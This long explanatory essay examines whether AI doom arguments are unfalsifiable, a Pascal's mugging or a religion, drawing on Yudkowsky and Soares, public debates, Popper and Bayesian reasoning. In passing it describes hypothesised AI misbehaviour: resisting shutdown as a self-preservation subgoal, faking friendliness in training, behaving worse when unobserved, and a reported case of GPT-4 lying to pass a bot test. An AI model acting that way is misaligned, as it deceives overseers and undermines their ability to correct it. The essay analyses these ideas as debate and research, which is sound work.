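# Three objections to AI doom arguments: that they are unfalsifiable, a Pascal's mugging, or a religion

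## The doom argument and the three objections

AI doom is the outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills all humans or permanently takes control of the future from them. Proponents of the doom argument think this is likely enough that major action is needed now. Skeptics reject that claim or the reasoning behind it. A person's estimate of the chance of doom is called p(doom), and people often state it without giving a date or defining the outcome exactly.

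The worry is about as old as the computer. In a June 2023 interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark traced it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people would most likely lose control to machines gradually. Books on the subject came much later, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry figures signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Brian Phillips recalled in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). The most uncompromising version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president.

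### The argument in steps

Versions differ in detail, but most share four steps:

1. AI will at some point exceed humans at nearly every mental task. Writers on the subject call such an AI a superintelligence.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended. An AI that pursues other goals is misaligned.
3. For most other goals, power is useful, and so is avoiding being switched off.
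4. Nobody can correct a mistake at that level, because the AI would be able to prevent it.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets out several reasons they give for the first step. AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it. AI systems that do AI research could speed up the work. No law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will be built.

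The second step depends on how engineers make these systems. To build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, they set up billions of numbers and let an optimization procedure adjust them until the outputs score well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell what behaviour they encode, much as parents cannot read a child's character from its DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares add a comparison with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus finds the comparison weak because evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, run clever tests and change course.

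An AI doesn't need feelings to have goals in the sense the argument uses. A chess program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and "wanting to win" is shorthand for that pattern. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, explained the third step to The Hub by saying that for almost any goal, "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation", which leads to controlling one's surroundings, including people. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and a fellow winner of the Turing Award, replied in his own interview that the drive to dominate comes from evolution in social species. He said that baboons have it, orangutans do not, and engineers will simply leave it out of AI. But Bengio's claim is that self-preservation and control are useful, which holds even for a machine with no instincts. LeCun's reply therefore works only if engineers can reliably choose what a machine aims at, which is the issue in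 the second step.

The fourth step separates AI from most other dangerous technologies, where people can learn from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe whose faults show only after launch. They say that tests on an AI too weak to kill anyone take place under different conditions from the ones that matter. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the break between safe and lethal systems should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, methods that worked on one generation of AI may carry over to the next, and the current generation can help with the research.

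The conclusion needs all four steps, so its probability is a product:

P(doom by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Small differences in the probability given to each step can greatly change the overall probability, as some invented figures show. Someone who gives each step 90% arrives at about 66%, while 60% for each step leads to only 13%, even though every step is then considered more likely than not. Reaching 99.5% requires about 99.9% on every step.

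The product is a lower bound on p(doom), because doom could also happen in other ways. Tegmark described one in which no machine rebels, but companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge lose to those that hand decisions to AI, until people are neither needed nor in control. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a debate recorded in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira likewise said that the outcome is lethal even if the first superintelligences do what their makers intend.

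### How sure the proponents are

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Yudkowsky has also given an unconditional estimate. He once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a confidence that Kraus calls premature. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

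More commonly, proponents see doom as no more than a serious chance. Kraus ends up with this view himself. The book did not persuade him, but he is unwilling to call even a "small" chance of extinction acceptable. People who share the worry still disagree widely. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson introduced a 2023 roundtable with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. All three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong, but who agreed with whom kept changing.

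The difference matters for what follows, because an objection to certainty may leave a 15% estimate standing.

### The objections

Some skeptics dispute one of the argument's four steps. The three objections here instead concern the kind of argument it is.

*It is unfalsifiable.* A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Skeptics say the doom argument rules out nothing that anyone could observe before the catastrophe, and nobody would be alive to observe anything afterward. If proponents can fit both a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one to their view, neither is evidence for it.

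*It is a Pascal's mugging.* In the thought experiment of that name, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to oblige the victim to hand it over. Skeptics say that the doom argument works the same way, by multiplying a tiny probability by the loss of the whole human future, and that sensible people do not act on such calculations.

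*It is a religion.* Belief in AI doom follows the pattern of millenarianism, the expectation that the world will soon be totally transformed and a chosen group saved. Skeptics infer that people believe in AI doom for the same reasons others join millenarian movements, and that outsiders should discount believers' testimony.

The unfalsifiability objection is about evidence, the mugging objection is about how to act on tiny probabilities, and the religion objection is about where a belief comes from. Any one can hold without the others. Nobody can test whether civilization would survive a full nuclear war, yet few people would call that danger minute. A lottery's odds are tiny but exactly known, so whether to buy a ticket is purely a question of how to act on them. A sect that worships a comet may still describe the comet's orbit correctly.

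The unfalsifiability and Pascal's mugging objections can also conflict. Calling the probability of doom tiny is an estimate, so a skeptic who has just said that no evidence bears on the question needs to explain where the estimate came from. By the formula above, a probability of one in a million requires about 3% on each of the four steps, or something near zero on one of them. Either is a substantive claim about AI. The skeptic could reply that untested claims start with a very low probability, but would then have to explain why "machines smarter than people will stay under control" is not also an untested claim. The skeptic could also consistently refuse to give any probability, high or low, but would then have to give up the mugging objection, which depends on the probability being tiny.

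### Into public debate

Two of the objections reached a wide audience through *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word essay that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published through his firm, a16z, in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

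Andreessen began by denying the third step. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code and has no goals because it is not alive, and he called the idea that it will decide to kill people a "category error". He then asked what would falsify the hypothesis and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and reported that proponents mostly answer that he cannot prove it won't happen. Andreessen made the religion charge last and at the greatest length. He copied out Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, inserting "AI risk doomers" as the believers and airstrikes on data centres as the dramatic events that save the world. He also wrote that many of those who warn of AI risk are "paid to be doomers".

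The essay contains only an undeveloped version of the mugging objection, a complaint that proponents turn a failure to rule out catastrophe into a case for drastic precaution. Its demand for testability is fair, but Andreessen also asserted that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and named no observation that would change his mind. Wikipedia's definition fits least well where it describes believers being rewarded in a purified world. The closest equivalent Andreessen could offer was that they would be "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

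Others soon compared Andreessen's own views to a religion. Writing in *The Economist* in late 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell described two warring cults, one terrified of godlike machines and one that worshipped progress. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen had published that October. If having creeds and patron saints discredits a view about AI, it discredits the optimists' view too.

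The arguments then moved to stages and podcasts. On 22 June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark faced LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at a sold-out hall in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat; Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) has the details. Before the speeches 67% of the audience backed the motion, by the figures in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*

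The interviews that The Hub recorded beforehand show the objections in use. LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets reliable, and said that if people cannot build a safe superintelligence they will not build one. When the interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, asked what he would need to see to become concerned, LeCun talked about why his friend Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind, but did not name any observation that would change his own. He did bet elsewhere in the conversation that language models of the present type would disappear within five years. Skeptics, like proponents, can be slow to say what would change their minds, even though they can make checkable forecasts when they want to.

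Mitchell came closer to the religion objection, in a mild form. She said some researchers "can believe their own speculations about what might happen too strongly", and that calling a product powerful enough to destroy humanity is good marketing. She also disputed one piece of evidence, newspaper reports that the model GPT-4 had hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had typed in everything and prompted the model toward the idea, and that the model had no access to the web.

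Bengio told Griffiths that once very powerful AI is widely available, it is "almost certain" that someone will direct it, by malice or by mistake, in ways that could lead to major catastrophe. He then asked, of a danger that might be a few years or a few decades off, "can we take a chance?" The question sounds like a Pascal's mugging out of context, but he was not appealing to a minute probability.

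Six days after the Toronto debate, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris discussed the same questions with Andreessen in *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023). According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris treated the risk as serious, while Andreessen maintained that fear of it was a category error and a superstition. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) records an August exchange between the programmer George Hotz and Yudkowsky. Hotz argued that the claim that AI's abilities will leap suddenly is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky answered that the speed is not essential, because a large enough gap between AI and people is dangerous even if it opens slowly.

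The dispute over evidence was discussed most fully on *Doom Debates*, a show hosted by Liron Shapira, who expects AI to cause extinction. In the November 2024 episode *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, he debated Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg for nearly three hours. Shapira took the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can assign to any event, even one that happens only once, and revise as evidence comes in. His guests followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them. On that view, a percentage for an unprecedented event adds nothing to the explanation behind it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a probability of doom is meaningful, rather than how high it is. Shapira devoted another episode to the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who considers such probabilities too unreliable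 to guide policy. One segment of that episode covered Pascal's wager.

### Autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after three years at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post was widely covered, and some commentators were amazed that he had left before his shares vested. Andreessen's charge that people are paid to be doomers does not explain Coxon well, since he gave up money by leaving, though that doesn't show his belief is true.

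Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Phillips complained in The Ringer that Hubinger seemed to have plucked the figure out of thin air. This complaint is about the evidence for the figure, which is far too large for the mugging objection to apply.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg agreed. President Trump rejected the push for stricter federal oversight and spoke of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

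The psychologist Steven Pinker had been deriding doom scenarios on social media, and on 20 September the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates reward showmanship and that bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He stood by his view that most of the scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He also denied that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

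Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, telling Pinker that his public writing on the subject had been dishonourable. He said that his argument about intelligence needed only the fact that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been more capable than the last, and the lack of any good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He also reminded Pinker of doubts Pinker had voiced about earlier models. The reply strongly supports the first step but does little for the other three. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is more relevant to the fourth, since an AI that must wait for slow experiments gives people more time to react.

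Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had co-written, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He also quoted Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker observed that these estimates made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

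## The objection that doom predictions cannot be tested

Skeptics who call the doom argument unfalsifiable usually start from the fact that nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, whereas forecasts about whether Rubio will be the Republican nominee can be checked in 2028. They take their standard of falsifiability from Karl Popper.

### Popper's criterion

In the 1930s Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if it rules out some possible observation. The usual view was that science differs from everything else because scientists confirm their theories by collecting observations. Popper thought this could not work, because no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. A single black swan proves that they are not, so he argued that scientists should look for the observation their theory rules out.

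Popper admired Einstein's general relativity because it implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the Sun, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. He contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue, so neither act could count as evidence against the theory.

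Popper's criterion separates scientific statements from unscientific ones, and he thought that untestable ideas could be both true and useful. Atomism was speculation for two thousand years before anyone could test it. The physicist David Deutsch, a prominent follower of Popper, told Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that on Popper's view all theories are conjectures, which need no credentials to enter science and which scientists drop once somebody has criticised them successfully. So even if the doom argument is unfalsifiable, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

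Skeptics also use the word for at least three different complaints:

- No observation could ever refute the claim.
- Some observation could refute it, but only when it is too late to matter.
- Proponents adjust the theory to fit whatever happens.

Predictions of other disasters show the difference. If someone says that the world will end "one day", no date can refute the claim. If an astronomer spots a comet a week before impact, the prediction is testable, but waiting for the result would be of little use. Someone who said that the world would end last Tuesday, and now says that it ended in a spiritual sense, has changed the theory after the prediction failed.

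### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the fullest version of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which argues against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin the piece by acknowledging that their critics think this work will destroy the world.

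Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for evidence for the theory behind their prediction. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods give an AI preferences very different from human ones. That is a theory about deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, which anyone can study. Barnett and colleagues call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligence. In the book's chapter with the main case for misalignment, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real models. The book's online appendix does list incidents with real models, but the two sides disagree about whether these are evidence of alien drives or human ones.

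Every day millions of people use present AI in situations that its training never covered, often after giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Barnett and colleagues count this good behaviour as direct evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very little evidence, because a company trained the model until it talked like a friendly assistant, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside. They argue that many different goals could lead an AI to play that role, and that most of them would turn out badly if a much more powerful AI pursued them.

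Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker could be acting out of kindness or plotting to poison everyone. One could even argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, and they see no more reason to take a similar theory about AI seriously.

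The example correctly shows that a hidden motive isn't probable just because it would fit the behaviour, but the comparison with AI is weaker. Poisoning seems absurd because we know a great deal about coworkers, who have human brains and upbringings and almost never poison their colleagues. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. The coworker also baked by choice. If the manager had fired every previous employee who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be poor evidence of generosity. And Yudkowsky and Soares's worry is closer to the thought that someone who bakes to win a promotion may stop after becoming the boss, which doesn't require believing that today's chatbots are secretly planning murder.

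On the forum LessWrong, S.K. annotated the essay passage by passage and offered another reason to discount good behaviour. S.K. argued that no present AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that the most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them. Both points may be right, but if weak AIs behave well whatever their goals, an informative test has to wait for an AI strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues were complaining about this problem.

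### Can anyone forecast new knowledge?

Deutsch argues more generally that the future of civilization depends on what people will come to know, which nobody can know in advance. This argument would disqualify most long-range forecasts. In 1900 nobody could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy production, because predicting the discovery would have meant already having made it. Deutsch adds that even someone who had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade and the climate would stay as it was, because they could not have foreseen the environmental movement's opposition to reactors.

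Deutsch calls forecasts "prophecy" when they ignore the effects of ideas that nobody has had yet. When Walker asked whether people should use figures like the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century to decide which risks to address, Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not." He made an exception for probabilities that come out of a good explanation, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit Earth. Some of his followers apply the argument to AI, saying that what future AIs can do and what defences people will have both depend on such ideas. They conclude that a scenario like *AI 2027* is prophecy, however many calculations support it.

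The argument works well against anyone who claims to know the content of future discoveries. But people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. An amateur playing Garry Kasparov can predict who will win without being able to predict Kasparov's moves. Skeptics object that chess has two sides, fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, none of which anyone can take for granted in a world of many people and many AIs. That is a good objection to the chess comparison, but it is no longer an objection to forecasting in general, because it concerns whether this particular forecast has a good explanation behind it.

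Deutsch told Walker that a legitimate prediction rests on a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. On that basis he is willing to predict that human activity will affect the atmosphere more in future, even though some unknown discovery could prove him wrong. He also praised the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which answered no and gave reasons why the system could not last. The Soviet Union outlived that date by seven years. Its fate depended on what millions of people would learn, believe and decide, yet Deutsch still thinks the book's reasoning was sound. If he is right, the doom argument has to be judged on how good its explanation is, and can't be dismissed just because doom depends on future knowledge.

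The same standard applies to optimists. Anyone confident that engineers will learn to control superintelligence in time is also forecasting knowledge that does not exist yet. So is Deutsch himself when he argues that only the rapid growth of knowledge can rescue civilization, though he gives reasons, one being that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilization.

### Refutable, but late

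The objection is right that no observation could refute the bare claim that AI will one day destroy us, since people could survive for another thousand years and it could still come true. But proponents usually make more specific predictions. A superintelligence built with present methods that left people alive and in charge would refute the title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers of *AI 2027* will know by 2031 whether its ending came true. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of doom within a decade is harder to refute. If the chance he has in mind is close to 10%, he too expects people to survive, so their survival would be only mild evidence against his estimate.

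The complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. If the forecast is right, the decisive observation will come too late for anyone to use. If it is wrong, people may find out only after building the thing it warned about. But this problem comes from the kind of danger being predicted, and it would exist whether or not the danger were real. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists had to judge whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They relied on calculation because the direct experiment was the thing they were worried about. Waiting for a refutation is a poor rule when it may come too late. In a talk that drew on the early work on the bomb, AI and covid-19, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2020) compared the Bayesian and Popperian attitudes. He found a place for both in science but argued that only the Bayesian attitude suits urgent decisions.

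The physicists could trust their calculation because it used facts about heat and nuclear reactions that they could check separately. Scientists test most large theories this way, by testing their parts. Nobody has watched the Sun run out of fuel, but scientists have tested the physics behind the prediction that it will. The steps of the doom argument also have consequences for existing AI, so researchers can check whether training produces the goals that engineers intended, and whether an AI pursuing a goal resists being switched off.

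Some skeptics complain that proponents describe so many routes to disaster that ruling one out only leads them to raise another. Aeroplanes can also crash in many ways, but aviation safety is still testable, because engineers can examine the faults one at a time, and each one they fix lowers the total risk. The complaint is fair only if the list of routes never ends.

However, the gap that proponents themselves stress between weak AI and superintelligence limits testing by parts. The bigger that gap is, the less any finding about present AI, reassuring or alarming, bears on superintelligence. Proponents therefore weaken their own case if they call today's models a poor guide to superintelligence and also cite those models' misbehaviour as a warning.

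Some proponents reply that they should not have to predict the intermediate stages, because an endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. Skeptics prefer the example of an asteroid, because an astronomer who knows that one will hit Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Both examples are sound, but the doom argument is more like the asteroid. Physicists can be sure about a single atom because they have watched enormous numbers of others decay, whereas nobody has watched other civilizations build superintelligence. Confidence about the endpoint therefore needs another source, and the obvious one is successful predictions along the way.

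When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that logical arguments count as evidence, not only experiments. The reader reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI to fake good behaviour during training, a smarter AI might think of it too. Another reader objected that the essay addressed a weak version of the argument, because an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences if its preferences merely differed from those of humanity as a whole.

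The first reader is right that a valid argument can justify belief, but some of this argument's premises are about what training does to an AI, which people have to learn by observation. The second reader's version is easier to defend because it rests on weaker assumptions, but it is also harder to test, because "different from humanity's preferences" rules out much less than "alien" does. Popper observed that, in general, the less content a theory has, the more probable it is and the harder it is to refute.

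### Is "AI will be safe" any better tested?

Proponents often reply that if "doom" is unfalsifiable, "safety" is too, because nobody can test two theories against each other until their predictions start to differ. It also makes no sense to treat untestability as evidence against doom, because that would raise the probability of safety by the same amount, even though safety has passed no more tests.

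One of two rejoinders is the logical point that "AI will never destroy us" is falsifiable, because a single catastrophe would refute it, while "AI will one day destroy us" is not. This is correct by Popper's definition, but it is not much use to skeptics, since only the catastrophe itself would refute their claim.

The better rejoinder is that a theory deserves more credit if it takes more risks. Barnett and colleagues think engineers can make AI safe in the ordinary way, by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. They say language models became far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A skeptic who had predicted that steady improvement would have taken a risk, because it might not have happened. How much credit the skeptic deserves depends on what proponents expected. If they had predicted that each model would be harder to control than the last, the skeptic did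 much better. If they had thought it could go either way, the skeptic still did somewhat better. If they too had expected weak models to become more obedient, neither side gains credit over the other.

The symmetry reply holds only where the two sides expect the same things. The rejoinder helps only skeptics who made a specific forecast, not those who said only that things would probably be fine. Even a successful forecast covers only AIs that could not have overpowered anyone. A skeptic might add that new technologies usually turn out to be manageable, so the burden of proof is on the pessimists. That may be a good argument, but it depends on the record of past technologies, not on falsifiability.

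### Evidence in degrees

Both sides often talk as if an observation must either refute a theory or leave it untouched. Most evidence does something in between. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, where "safety" means that doom does not happen:

P(doom | observation) = P(observation | doom) × P(doom) ÷ [P(observation | doom) × P(doom) + P(observation | safety) × P(safety)]

Suppose someone starts with a p(doom) of 10% and is watching for a certain worrying behaviour in AIs. They think the behaviour is 80% likely to appear if doom is coming and 60% likely if it is not. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 100 headed for doom and 900 safe. The behaviour appears in 80 of the doomed worlds and 540 of the safe ones. If it appears, the probability of doom rises to 80 out of 620, or about 13%. If it does not, 20 doomed worlds and 360 safe ones remain, and the probability falls to about 5%.

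The behaviour was more likely under doom, but seeing it barely changed the probability of doom because it was also likely under safety. If it had been only 10% likely under safety, seeing it would have left 80 doomed worlds and 90 safe ones, making the probability of doom about 47%. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The ratio is 1.33 in the first case and 8 in the second.

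| Chance of the observation if doom is coming | Chance if it is not | p(doom) if it occurs | p(doom) if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 1% | 36% | 9.6% |

All the figures are invented. In the third row, the observation is equally likely whether or not doom is coming, so it changes nothing, which is what "untestable" means when evidence comes in degrees. The last row is relevant to the cookies. Suppose some flagrant kind of misbehaviour is rare in present AI either way, but five times as likely if doom is coming. A proponent can then consistently treat one such incident as serious evidence for doom and its absence as very weak evidence against it, but can't consistently treat its absence as no evidence at all. If good behaviour leaves the probability of doom at exactly 10%, the misbehaviour must be equally likely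 either way, and then an incident leaves the probability at 10% too. By the same arithmetic, skeptics who find friendly chatbots reassuring have to find hostile ones at least somewhat worrying.

Deutsch rejects the whole procedure because he thinks theories do not have probabilities. He cited to Walker a 1980s proof by Popper and the philosopher David Miller. They split a theory into a part that the observation logically implies and a remainder, and showed that the observation never makes the remainder more probable. In the first example, the remainder is "either doom is coming or the behaviour will not appear". It is true in 460 of the 1,000 worlds at the start, but in only 80 of the 620 left once the behaviour has appeared, so its probability falls from 46% to 13%. The arithmetic is correct, but the remainder started high mainly because the behaviour might not have appeared, and that possibility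 has gone. The probability of doom itself has still risen from 10% to 13%, and this is the probability that matters to someone deciding what to do.

### Adjusting the theory afterwards

Bayes' theorem also shows what is wrong with adjusting a theory to fit the facts. Someone who says that misbehaviour is 80% likely if doom is coming has only 20% left for good behaviour. If good behaviour follows, they cannot claim to have thought it 80% likely as well. Adler's followers did something similar when they counted both men at the water's edge as support for his theory.

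Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making untestable predictions. The two were writing about misalignment long before language models existed. According to the essay, they foresaw neither the models nor how easily companies would get AI this capable to behave in a friendly way, and whenever new evidence seemed to contradict their theory, they said the theory had been compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made them vague enough to fit any evidence.

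Only one of the three complaints is a reason to trust the theory less, namely that proponents keep changing what it predicts. The claim that nothing could refute doom is false of the versions that proponents usually defend. A decisive test would come too late, which is a good reason not to be nearly certain but is no evidence that doom is unlikely. Neither the symmetry reply nor the point about degrees helps a proponent who keeps changing the predictions. Still, this complaint is about how particular people have argued, and settling it requires looking at what they wrote beforehand. It may apply to Yudkowsky and Soares but not to *AI 2027*, which gives a scenario with dates.

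Adjusting a theory to fit awkward evidence can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This was legitimate because they could work out where to look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The idea that friendly AIs are only playing a role could be legitimate for the same reason. If it is right, models should behave worse when they believe nobody is watching than when they believe they are being tested, and researchers can check that long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

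## The objection that doom arguments are a Pascal's mugging

Tests like these matter only to someone whose conclusion depends on how probable doom is. Skeptics who call the doom argument a Pascal's mugging suspect that its proponents would reach the same conclusion at almost any probability, because even a tiny chance of losing the whole human future seems enough to justify it. The name comes from a thought experiment that Yudkowsky based on Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God.

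### From the wager to the mugging

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the mathematician Blaise Pascal conceded that we do not know whether God exists but argued that belief is the best bet anyway. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity of bliss. If not, the believer has wasted some time on worship. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists.

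The usual objection is that there are many possible gods. One might reward only Muslims and another only atheists, so every choice has some chance of an infinite reward and the calculation favours none of them.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with very large finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. The arrows are mathematical notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger still.

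Yudkowsky argued that the mugger's threat may grow faster than it loses credibility. Under one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write. An extra arrow might make the threat a hundred times less probable, while the number of victims grows far more than a hundredfold. Considering other possible muggers doesn't solve the problem either, because finite threats would have to cancel exactly, and any small difference left over would still outweigh everything else.

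Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to follow such calculations would pay the mugger. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the reasoning.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back 100 the next day. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that he would, so the mugger raises his offer to 20,000 livres. Pascal objects that a stranger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

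The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra ones:

(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

If *p* is the probability that the mugger delivers and *N* is the size of the reward, the expected gain is *p* × *N*. While they were discussing money, Pascal lowered *p* as the mugger raised *N*. A mugger gains nothing by promising more if *p* falls at least as fast as *N* rises. Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to name a single probability for promises of every size, which let the mugger choose whatever *N* he needed. Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to create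 the real difficulty, because he would happily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 1,000 quadrillion.

### Septillions of future people

The objection is strongest against proponents who count future generations. If humanity survives, it might last for millions of years and settle other planets. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a writer who takes AI risk seriously describes how "very silly people" have used this prospect. If the future could contain a septillion people (a one followed by 24 zeros), an action with one chance in a sextillion (21 zeros) of securing that future saves 1,000 lives in expectation, more than most people will save in a career.

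Anyone who reasons like this doesn't need to argue about AI. If a skeptic shows that doom is a million times less likely than proponents thought, they can reply that the future may be a million times larger. Evidence would matter only if it reduced the probability to zero, which it never does.

The same reasoning would justify almost anything else. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger tries to get a free pint out of a descendant of Pascal. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. There is always some such chance. Delaying someone on the way home might change which child they conceive, and that child might become the wisest person in history, or a tyrant. Human extinction might clear the way for a happier species of intelligent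 crab, and nobody can say whether the probability of that is above or below one in a sextillion.

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, imagined a world that paid its muggers, where con artists claiming to be aliens in need of help ended up with nearly all the planet's resources. He would tell such a person that he would gladly help a real alien, so he has to save his money until somebody produces evidence. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a related "many muggers" response, modeled on the many gods objection to Pascal's wager.

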